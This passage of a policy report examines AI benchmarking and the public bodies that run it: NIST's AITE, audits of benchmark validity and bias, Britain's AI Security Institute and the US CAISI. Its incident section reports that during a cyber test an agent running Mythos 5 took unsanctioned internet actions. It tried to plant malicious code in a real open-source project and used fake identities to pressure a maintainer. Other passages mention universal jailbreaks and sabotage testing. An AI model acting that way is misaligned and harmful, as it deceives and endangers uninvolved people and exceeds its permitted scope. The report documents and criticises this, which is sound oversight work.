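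micro1 also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Esposito is its chief economist, as his biography in Tech Policy Press' *Mark Esposito* states. The company lists Zhang at Harvard University, but Zhang had already written a paper with Esposito, micro1's chief executive Ali Ansari and another employee. In it, Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, argue that AI will always need people to evaluate and correct it, and estimate that this work could occupy 5% to 7% of all labour in the long run. Ansari (2026), in *Human data will be a $1 trillion/year market*, sees a "non-zero probability" that annual spending on such work will exceed that sum.

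*The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends that public institutes recruit elite evaluators and suggests that market rates may underpay them. A company that supplies evaluators would benefit if governments agreed, which is a reason to want independent evidence on how scarce these experts are before a government sets a budget. This interest does not affect the mathematics, which anyone can check, or the argument about α, which does not use the wage data. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that the data do not establish the full social value of difficult test items.

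### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

On July 24, 2026, NIST published the road map for its latest evaluation programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). In the first three tests, models analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST announcement, 2026). AITE is separate from CAISI, the NIST centre that tests the most advanced models. A March briefing by NIST (2026) lists CAISI alongside the Information Technology Laboratory, which runs AITE.

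Participation is voluntary. Data providers contribute a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and learn how well leading models do that task. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others. NIST keeps the data in a closed testing environment to prevent contamination. In its road map, NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard listing each model by name, with its scores and a measure of their uncertainty.

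The programme launched with results from one model, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tests, including some on sensitive but unclassified government data. The timing depends on NIST's capacity and how many organisations want to take part.

AITE takes much of its design from TREC. NIST's *Text Retrieval Conference (TREC)* (2000) shows that the same laboratory co-sponsored both. In each programme, NIST acts as a neutral host, outsiders propose many of the tasks, and competitors volunteer to be scored in the same way on the same data. Neither programme requires anyone to pass a test before selling a product.

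NIST also has a similar say over which subjects are tested. TREC's committee chose among proposed tracks, and in AITE's early phases NIST will select datasets by how easy they are to add and how much impact it expects. A subject can enter AITE only if someone provides a suitable private dataset, which favours fields where organisations already hold data. The road map does not describe how people affected by a model could request a test, or how anyone could contest a score.

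The biggest change from TREC to AITE is who holds the test. TREC gave participants the documents and queries, let them run their own systems, and later released the answers. AITE brings the models to the data and does not release the data. This is close to Esposito and Zhang's recommendation to keep test items secret but be open about procedures.

Keeping test data secret prevents researchers from reusing it, a problem TREC mostly avoided. In RTI's survey, 85% of those who had used TREC's test collections called them very important to their research, and 55% of those who had attended its workshops said the same of the workshops. Almost half of all respondents had used the collections for tasks that TREC never set. Researchers will not be able to reuse AITE's data in this way, and the road map does not mention a workshop. AITE's leaderboard will be open to everyone, but it is a much smaller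 public good than a test that anyone can take away and use. RTI's figure of $3.35 to $5.07 per dollar is therefore a poor guide to what AITE will return.

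## What audits of existing benchmarks find missing

Researchers and companies have already published hundreds of benchmarks for general-purpose models, so a government considering funding more would want to know what the existing ones lack. Four recent audits offer some answers, covering how well benchmark builders justify their tests, whose lives the questions describe, whether the tests suit government work, and which scores companies advertise.

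### Evidence that tests measure what they claim

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 with a small OpenAI model. Then 29 experts read the 522 papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, they recorded what the benchmark's builders meant to measure, which tasks they used, how they scored them and what they concluded.

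Most of the benchmarks (78%) included a definition of the ability they were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were open to dispute, as any definition of "harmlessness" is. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

Reusing an old exam as a benchmark can produce a test that doesn't fit its purpose. AIME, an American school mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that people can work with on paper. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on AIME is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers.

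A model can also do well for the wrong reason. Eriksson and colleagues describe an image model that seemed good at spotting collapsed lungs on X-rays because it was spotting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%.

A test can still be valid when its builders don't defend its validity in writing, and the reviewers mostly recorded what builders had written. Some of their judgements were also debatable, and two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately well. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it may not represent the tests that matter most commercially.

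### How values enter a test

Some gaps come from carelessness. Others come from choices that every benchmark builder has to make, starting with the subject.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists the 231 benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. The most popular was the 2025 AIME, whose questions appeared in 46.8% of the announcements the study analysed. Several other popular tests are presented as covering general knowledge or reasoning but focus heavily on science. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, and GPQA Diamond consists entirely of chemistry, physics and biology. Across the five most popular tests of this kind, 7% of the questions are about law and 3% are about art and design.

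None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias or safety. However, Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the longer technical documents where developers usually put those results. Their finding is therefore about what companies advertise, and companies may test much more.

Medicine has a similar mismatch between the available tests and what people need. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study that compared clinical benchmarks with the tasks medical staff wanted AI to help with. The tasks where staff most urgently wanted help had no benchmark. The example comes from their review of about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. Because they looked only for criticism, the review is a good catalogue of what can go wrong but cannot show how often these problems occur.

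Benchmark builders often draw their questions from whatever text is plentiful. In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) studied the papers behind 30 popular benchmarks and the data in 20 of them. They matched the people and places in the questions to entries in Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia, and looked up each one's gender, occupation, religion or location.

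Men far outnumbered women in the benchmarks based on Wikipedia. One of these, DROP, draws on history articles and summaries of American football games. In CommonsenseQA, which is meant to test everyday knowledge, 179 questions contained "he", "man" or "his", and 49 contained "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 datasets with enough data to check. The United States accounted for 56% of the locations in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions people typed into Google. All but one of the 30 benchmarks were only in English.

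Whether a skew is a flaw depends on the test's purpose. A fair sample of what English speakers ask Google would probably lean towards the United States too. BoolQ could be suitable for testing a search assistant with mostly American users but still be a poor test of world knowledge.

Kraft and colleagues report that the men in GSM8K are often athletes and the women often entertainers. But GSM8K's problems are mostly about invented people, like Beth with her cookies, so the matching method may have assigned some of them the occupations of celebrities with the same names.

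Someone also has to decide which answers are correct, which is harder for moral questions than for arithmetic problems. Eriksson and colleagues mention criticism of benchmarks that take their standard of ethics from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. A government can also dictate the correct answers, as China does for some political questions.

Readers often cannot find out whose judgement an answer key reflects. Of the 30 benchmarks that Kraft and colleagues studied, 29 relied on people to write or label items. The papers for 17 of these contained no information about who those people were, and none included their age, gender or ethnicity. The researchers therefore could not test whether these people's backgrounds explain the skews in the data.

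The metric then determines which mistakes count. If 10 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease, a model that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate but misses every case. It scores zero if the metric is the share of sick patients it finds. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81% of the benchmarks used a simpler rule for at least part of the score, an exact match with the answer key, as GSM8K does.

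Finally, builders usually average the results, and a high average can hide failure for a small group. Take an invented benchmark of 1,000 questions about welfare benefits, of which 50 concern disabled claimants:

| | Other claimants (950 questions) | Disabled claimants (50 questions) | Share of all questions correct | Average of the two groups' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 931 correct (98%) | 15 correct (30%) | 94.6% | 64% |
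| Model B | 874 correct (92%) | 45 correct (90%) | 91.9% | 91% |

An ordinary leaderboard would rank Model A first, even though Model A gives disabled claimants the wrong answer 70% of the time. Averaging the two groups' scores puts Model B far ahead, but this is also a value judgement, because it counts each question about a disabled claimant 19 times as much as any other.

Real benchmarks have revealed smaller gaps of this kind. For *BBQ* (2021), Parrish, Chen and colleagues wrote questions about groups that face prejudice in the United States. Even when the text gave models enough information to answer, they were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate if the right answer fitted a stereotype. On questions about gender, the gap was more than five points for most models. Those models are now old, but the method still works because the questions have labels that let anyone split the score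 in this way.

### Benchmarks for government work

Governments are also customers for AI, and they have particular reasons to care about cost, fairness and correct procedure. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, searched more than 1,300 papers for benchmarks that would help an official decide whether to use an AI agent. They took their criteria from public administration research. A language model labelled the papers, and the researchers labelled 54 themselves as a check. The percentages below come from those 54 papers.

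| Criterion | What a benchmark needs to meet it | Researchers' labels | Model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-based | Separate tasks that build on one another, as in real casework | 8.8% | 27.3% |
| Realistic | Work that people are actually paid to do, with realistic data | 46.9% | 63.6% |
| Specific to the public sector | Tasks that government bodies carry out, or that face the same legal demands | 23.5% | 15.2% |
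| Cost | A measure of what the agent costs to run | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| Fairness | A measure of how results differ between groups | 8.8% | 9.1% |

The researchers chose the papers to include at least two examples of each kind, so these percentages are not estimates for the whole field. In the full search, 20.7% of papers reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and only one paper reported both. Eight benchmarks were both process-based and specific to the public sector, covering subjects such as court work, climate finance and logistics, but no benchmark met every criterion.

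A benchmark of judicial work by Shen and colleagues (2025) comes fairly close to passing the test. It is one of the eight that are process-based and specific to the public sector, and it also measures fairness, which is unusual for a benchmark whose main subject is something else. It fails because it does not report cost. A court could use it to learn something about how an agent treats different groups, but not whether the agent would be affordable.

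Process matters because officials do more than make decisions. To handle a benefit claim, they gather documents, check them, apply the rules and explain the outcome, and an early mistake can spoil every later step. Rystrøm and colleagues note that reviews of failed government algorithms, including one used for Dutch benefits, often attribute the failures to too much attention to the decision and too little to the steps around it.

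The fairness criterion is easy to meet because a benchmark passes if its builders report any suitable measure, such as separate scores for different languages. Choosing the right measure is harder because it depends on how the AI will be used. A government might want equal accuracy for every group when sorting job applications, but for medical diagnosis it might care more that accuracy never falls below a safe minimum for anyone.

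Rystrøm and colleagues argue that labelling errors do not threaten their main conclusion, because people were generally stricter than the model. People were stricter on the process and realism criteria but more generous on public-sector relevance, so the model may have missed some suitable benchmarks. Its instructions also excluded healthcare, which is a public service in many countries. Neither problem explains the shortage of benchmarks that measure both cost and fairness, since it appeared in papers on every subject.

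### The argument that benchmarking is unjust

Branford and Kraft's criticism of FrontierMath is part of a larger argument that the present system of benchmarking is a structural injustice. They take the concept from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that ordinary behaviour that seems acceptable in each case can add up to a system that regularly benefits some groups at the expense of others.

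The argument is that developers work on what benchmarks reward, because topping a popular one brings prestige, customers and trust. Good training data is expensive, and if the popular tests mostly contain questions about Western countries, developers have less reason to pay for data about other regions, since it does little for a model's score. Wealthy institutions create many of the most influential benchmarks, and some of these institutions also build the models.

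Branford and Kraft argue that this harms people through four of Young's five "faces of oppression". Companies exploit outside researchers by profiting from their work on benchmarks. The system marginalises people who cannot afford to compete or who work on neglected languages. Users are powerless because they must rely on scores they cannot check or contest. One group's idea of a good answer also becomes the standard for everyone, which Young called cultural imperialism.

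Nobody has to intend any of this. But the philosopher McKeown calls a structural injustice "avoidable" when powerful agents could end it and do not, as with homelessness in rich countries. Branford and Kraft put benchmarking in this category because the leading developers have the power to change it.

They also address the objection that anyone is free to publish a benchmark, replying that few people can get the rest of the field to use theirs. Another objection is that advanced research is simply expensive. They reply that it looks that way because the benchmarks define what counts as advanced.

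Among highlighted benchmarks, Baack and colleagues found that 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in universities. Industry's share was 64.5% among benchmarks published in 2025 and highlighted by Western developers. Developers had also helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores.

There is less evidence that the whole field is chasing the same few standards. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63% appeared in the announcements of only one developer, although almost three-quarters of the announcements included at least one of five popular general-knowledge tests. Companies seem to have plenty of freedom to choose tests on which their models do well. This still supports the complaint that users are powerless, because they cannot compare two models if the developers report different tests.

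The least certain claim is that skewed benchmarks make models worse for the people they leave out. None of the four audits measured this. Kraft and colleagues counted the people and places in the questions but did not compare models' scores on them. A model might serve a region badly because there is little text about it online, or because its developer sees little profit there. Changing the benchmarks would then help less than Branford and Kraft expect. Researchers could test the claim by adding questions about a neglected region to a popular benchmark and checking whether later models improve on a separate, secret set of questions about the same region.

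If there is a harm, some of it is clearly avoidable, because a developer can report separate scores by language or group with almost no extra work once the questions have the right labels. Audits can't settle whether failing to do so is an injustice or just bad practice, because that is a moral question.

### In defence of narrow tests

Branford and Kraft write that weak evidence of validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". Bean and colleagues' assessment of GSM8K suggests a milder conclusion. They noted that its builders had not analysed models' errors, and they recommended adding a held-out set of questions. They also thought contamination had probably raised scores, but still judged the benchmark "generally valid" as a test of school mathematics. They wanted more clarity where people treat a score as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

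On this view, a test does not have to represent everyone or everything. An arithmetic test in English can be good as long as nobody presents it as a test of intelligence. Some builders are careful not to overstate what their tests represent. The paper introducing GPQA, the science test from which GPQA Diamond comes, does not claim that its questions are representative of those that arise in scientific practice, and says so.

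But companies often leave out these limits when they launch a product. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. Others listed it under headings such as reasoning or "cost-efficient intelligence". Even when builders state a test's limits clearly, they have no control over how developers describe the scores.

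Branford and Kraft accept part of this defence, since they too want evaluations limited to a particular place and use. The remaining disagreement is about which narrow tests people build, because even a hundred accurately described mathematics tests would not measure how well a model handles a benefit claim.

### Which gaps public money would fill

Benchmark builders could close several of these gaps at little extra cost by defining what they are measuring, publishing margins of error and describing the people who wrote the answers. Outsiders, including the public bodies that already fund research, could insist on these steps, as they could on disclosure of funding. Only 0.4% of the benchmark authors counted by Baack and colleagues had a government affiliation, but that figure understates the state's role because many academics work on public grants. For example, public research funders in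 Britain, Switzerland and the United States supported members of the team that reviewed the 445 benchmarks.

Non-industry funding does not guarantee that a benchmark will represent society. Of the 30 benchmark papers that Kraft and colleagues examined, 13 had authors from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, and eight had authors from the University of Washington, a public university. None of the 30 gave better representation of society as a reason for building the benchmark, so a public funder that wanted this would have to ask for it.

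Paying for a test also does not help if developers can ignore it. The bias benchmark BBQ has been available since 2021, yet no developer advertised a bias score in the 2025 announcements. Developers might ignore another bias benchmark too. A government could do more by running existing tests on every major model and publishing the results.

Separate scores for small groups are a better candidate for public money, because they are expensive and developers have little reason to pay for them. In the welfare example, Model B's 90% score for disabled claimants has a margin of error of about eight points, because it comes from 50 questions. Reducing the margin to three points would take nearly 400 questions, and almost 8,000 for 20 groups, many of them written by people who know the groups' circumstances.

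Tests of whole administrative processes are another good candidate for public funding. They require realistic case files, which governments hold but often cannot publish, and officials who know how to handle each case properly. A benefits agency has reason to pay for such a test, since it needs to know whether an AI agent works before using it on the public. But other agencies could use much of the same test, so a central budget would help prevent underinvestment. The same reasoning applies to the clinical tasks that still lack benchmarks, at least where the state runs the hospitals.

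Officials would still have to make the same choices as any other benchmark builder, such as which groups to report separately, which answers to accept and how low a score to tolerate. Branford and Kraft want regulators to provide places where the people affected can debate and contest these decisions. They do not say who would decide when those people disagree.

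## The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the part of the British government that tests the most capable AI models, often before release. The government funds it, so it does not have to sell its services to the companies whose models it tests. But no law requires those companies to cooperate, so the institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

### From a taskforce to an institute

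The government set up a taskforce on general-purpose models in 2023 with an initial £100 million. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, and the number later passed 100. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing skilled people into government even though private companies pay more.

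The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the 2025 Spending Review included £240 million for the institute. Spread evenly over the three or four years the review covers, that is £60 million to £80 million a year. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for testing new systems, research and technical standards. These sums are large for this kind of work; TREC, NIST's series of search tests, cost $29 million over 19 years.

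The institute's legal position is weaker than its budget suggests. It began as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no Act of Parliament defines what it does. The government abolished that department in July 2026. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) and Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reported that AI policy and engagement with the institute were moving to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. On November 30, the institute's website carried its two directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The footer below the letter still listed the institute as part of the abolished department.

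In its response to a report by MPs, the government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). It had not done so by November 2026, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* noted that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI.

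A law could protect the institute from ministers by making it a separate body with a fixed purpose, or it could give the institute power over developers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supports independence without a regulatory role, arguing that acting as a regulator would threaten the AI Security Institute's standing as a trusted technical body. That risk is real, since a company's engineers will probably talk less freely to a body that can punish the company. But another body would then need the power to act on what the institute finds.

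### Access by permission

The institute's access to unreleased models stems from a voluntary agreement at the Bletchley summit. Months later, in May 2024, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised reports that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, according to Computer Weekly. Research Professional News reported that the MPs called this a "major concern".

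Developers that cooperate can give the institute early access to a model. They also let it switch off some of the filters that companies usually put around a model to block dangerous requests, so that it can find out what the underlying model can do. Tests of the public version mainly show how well the filters work.

If a developer refuses access, the institute can ask again or ask ministers to apply pressure. It can also test the public version after release, but by then any danger the model poses has already reached the public. It cannot fine the developer or delay the launch. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers to demand access.

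The possibility that developers would refuse to give the institute their models became real in September 2026. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, which led to a question to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in the Commons. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that both companies would keep new models from the institute, which was Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

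The White House may have been a bigger obstacle to testing than the companies. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), published in October, cited reports in The Telegraph that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. If the reports are right, the institute needs the consent of the US government as well as the developers. A British law compelling companies to share models would help less than it seems to, because an American company could face contradictory orders from London and Washington.

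Models with downloadable weights are an exception, since the institute can run them on its own computers without asking. The institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Testing open models is therefore a partial substitute for early access. The government can use it to learn roughly what leading closed models could do some months ago, but that is late if the aim is to prepare for them.

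Koivula and Tlaie's worry about evaluators that depend on their clients also applies to the institute, though in a different form. Public funding removes the financial conflict of interest, since a developer cannot cut the institute's budget. But a developer can still stop sharing models, and an institute that fears this has a reason to be tactful.

### What the money produces

In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which is the output that outsiders can use most easily. A tester supplies a set of test items, instructions for how the model should attempt them and a scoring rule. Inspect then gives each item to the model, records the response and calculates the score. To run GSM8K, for example, a tester would load its word problems and scoring rule. The same code can run the test on another company's model.

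If two testers using Inspect get different scores for the same model, a third person can find out why, provided both published their code. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AI safety nonprofits around the world have adopted the institute's tools, and Inspect's users include Epoch AI and METR.

Inspect fits the economic definition of a public good better than most benchmarks do. An additional user costs the institute almost nothing, and unlike test questions, the software does not become less useful when models are exposed to it. The institute can give Inspect away and still keep its most sensitive questions secret. Its value to users is harder to judge. Adoption by respected organisations is good evidence that it works, but estimating how much money it saves would require something like RTI's survey of TREC's users, which would face the same difficulties.

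The institute also publishes results. Its first exercise, in May 2024, covered models that were already public. It has since started a regular Frontier AI Trends Report on what the most advanced systems can do. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers once needed only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. With a later generation of models, they needed several hours, about 40 times as long. This is an encouraging sign for developers' safeguards, but the testers still got past them, and a determined criminal may be willing to spend several hours doing the same.

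The trends report avoids policy recommendations, but the government uses the institute's work. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a warning that ministers sent to companies in April 2026. Shortly before, the institute had found that Anthropic's Mythos was substantially better at cyberattacks than any other model it had tested. In November, Burnham read MPs part of the directors' letter, in which they warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne, records the prime minister's promise to release the letter that afternoon.

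Less of the institute's work on unreleased models is visible from outside. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the parent department's annual report, say the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities before models went on sale. Developers have an obvious reason to fix weaknesses they are told about, but the count comes from the department that funded the tests, and it does not show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the companies fixed. In 2024, interviewees told the Ada Lovelace Institute that evaluations did not always change what companies did or whether they released a model.

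The institute spends some of its money on grants to outside researchers, who choose their own methods but work on subjects set by the institute. Its Alignment Project pays for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In February 2026 it announced 60 grants and a total fund of £27 million, including money from partners. In 2024 the government had announced an £8.5 million programme on "systemic" safety, meaning the effects of AI on society and infrastructure.

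### The change of name and remit

On February 14, 2025, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It wanted the institute to concentrate on the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit crimes. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The government meant "security" in the institute's name to cover more than protection against criminals and hostile states. In a letter to Parliament, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report's warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute has continued to study the risk from the models themselves. For example, it tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when they worked as coding assistants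 inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case.

AI Now, an American research organisation that is often critical of the industry, objected to the institute's turn towards defence. It pointed to the institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and to recent announcements by AI companies that they would supply models for national security. AI Now argued that these models are themselves a threat to national security because attackers can exploit their weaknesses. The partnership could help if the institute uses it to find those weaknesses, but an institute with a stake in the military's adoption of AI may be slower to advise against it.

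Others cared more about what the new remit left out. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute had complained that evaluations seemed to serve "corporate needs or academic curiosity" more than the interests of the public or regulators. It also found that people affected by AI had little part in designing evaluations, and suggested that governments could require more public participation. A public institute with a large budget was an obvious place to try this, but ministers specifically said it would not focus on bias, which many affected people care about.

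The institute's work changed less than the announcement of its new name implied. Its first published results, released nine months before the renaming, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and models' ability to act on their own, with no heading for bias. After the renaming, the institute continued to study AI's effects on people and published a large study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades its users.

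There is also a decent argument for specialising. Anyone can run BBQ, a public bias benchmark, on a released model, but testing whether a model can help make a weapon requires secret questions, experts with security clearance and, ideally, a version of the model without filters. Few organisations outside government can get all three.

But leading developers did not advertise any bias scores in their 2025 announcements. The institute already has the staff and software to run bias tests on every major model and publish the scores, and the cost would be tiny next to £240 million. The government gave good reasons for putting weapons first, but they are much weaker reasons for announcing that the institute would not focus on bias, which it could have measured alongside its weapons work.

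Freedom of speech is a harder subject because a government body that scored models on how they discuss politics would have to decide which answers count as balanced, and opposition parties would reasonably suspect ministers of influencing that decision. Leaving the subject out of the institute's work may protect its reputation for neutrality, even if the subject is important.

Because no Act defines the institute's remit, ministers could change it by announcement, without a vote in Parliament, and a later government could reverse the change the same way. This makes it easy to respond to new dangers, but it also leaves people who disagree with the choice of subjects with no formal procedure for contesting it.

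### Ministers, committees and auditors

Ministers decide the institute's budget and broad purpose, and some of its senior staff also work for them directly. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would become vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce. In October, the institute was one of the bodies behind the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release promoting the government's measures.

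These ties help findings reach the prime minister quickly, as the directors' letter did. They are less helpful when a finding is inconvenient, because the government wants businesses and public services to use more AI, and the institute has no legal independence to rely on if a minister wants to keep a bad result quiet.

Kyle promised in 2025 to keep both Houses of Parliament informed about the institute. Select committees, groups of MPs who question officials and publish recommendations, have also looked at it several times. In 2024 the science committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team and raised the problem of access. In September 2026 the committee's chair wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough after an incident involving the AI companies OpenAI and Hugging Face.

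The Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute in July 2026, during an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The institute did not confirm the request for almost two months, then offered a date during a parliamentary recess. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), told the institute's director that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The institute was dealing with a security incident for part of that time, but the delay still reflects poorly on its accountability.

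*Guardrails for growth*, the committee's November report, praises the institute's work as "invaluable" and identifies ten gaps in the arrangements around it. The gaps include the lack of legal powers to obtain models, the lack of power to stop a release, and the absence of independent checks on companies' safety claims. The committee thinks a government that answers to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts, with research as a guide. Developers currently make the final decision about releasing a model, even if the institute disagrees with their safety assessment.

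The reorganisation has made it less clear who scrutinises the institute. The business committee examines the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but responsibility for the institute went to the Cabinet Office. The AI minister has a post in both departments, which may help. In August, Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* reported that the science committee had written to three secretaries of state to ask where the abolished department's teams would go.

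The National Audit Office, which audits government departments for Parliament, covers the institute's spending when it audits the parent department's accounts. This audit checks whether the department has reported its finances properly, so it would not reveal, for example, that a test of biological knowledge used badly chosen questions. The office can also study whether a public body gives value for money, but for secret tests it would need outside experts with access to the questions. Publication in a scientific journal, as with the persuasion study, exposes the institute's methods to more expert criticism than an audit or a committee hearing does.

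### Who answers for harm during a test

In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, an AI agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. The agent created fake identities to pressure the person who approved the project's changes, but that person rejected the code.

The institute made the episode public within about nine days. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the test, ten of which involved a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm. The institute notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind. It also contacted other people who had been targeted.

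According to the institute's report, staff had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters, both common practice in such tests. The institute admits that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. Some faulty instructions also led agents to believe that they could not complete the task without exceeding its limits. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, highlighted the institute's admission that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

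The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, adding checks that tasks can be solved in the intended way, and reviewing old tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. Its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, found that telling the model its target was a real person did not make attacks less frequent.

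The institute presents some of the episode in a way that favours itself. It describes the episode as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover, although the test was meant to measure how well models attack simulated networks, and the alert came from a general security alarm on July 28, three days after the behaviour began. Staff then stopped all the tests within an hour. The institute also says that, in several cases, only human vigilance kept the behaviour from succeeding, but some of the vigilant people were members of the public who had never agreed to take part in a government experiment.

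The institute and the model's developer, Anthropic, share responsibility for the incident. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the institute as the "deployer" on its page *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)*. That label has no legal force but is reasonable, because the institute set the task and opened the internet connection. Anthropic had trained a model that deceived people without being told to. In its review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

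If the code had gone into the project and damaged its users' computers, they could have tried to sue the government under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, which allows claims against the Crown for negligence by its staff. They would have had to prove that staff had not taken reasonable care and that this had caused their loss. English courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. The institute's admissions would have helped the users' case, so a victim would depend heavily on the institute's willingness to publish. The business committee's list of ten gaps includes weak liability and the absence of mandatory incident reporting.

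A public evaluator has two advantages over a private one here. MPs can question the minister responsible for it, even when nobody has suffered a loss that a court would recognise. It can also afford to pay compensation, whereas a small nonprofit that caused serious damage in a similar test might go bankrupt.

The institute said in its report that it intended to have METR conduct an independent review, and that the two were still deciding its scope. METR knows the subject well, but it also tests AI agents and may share the institute's assumptions about normal practice. After a plane crash, Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch decides for itself what to examine, and the airline does not choose the investigator. Britain has no equivalent body for AI, so the institute had to choose its own reviewer.

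## The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre

The US government's main tester of advanced AI models is a small office in NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Like Britain's AI Security Institute, it needs developers' permission to test unreleased models and has no law setting out its purpose. It has much less money than the British institute, and the White House has given it a more openly political job.

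### From AI safety to "super intelligence"

The Biden administration set up the centre as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the new Trump administration was including the institute in its mass firings of probationary federal employees. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was new. A week earlier, Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

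In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the title of its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. CAISI stayed inside NIST and became the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI, according to a NIST staff presentation (2025). Its tasks included writing security guidelines, helping companies develop voluntary standards and making voluntary testing agreements with them. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump then told CAISI to evaluate the leading Chinese models and publish the results.

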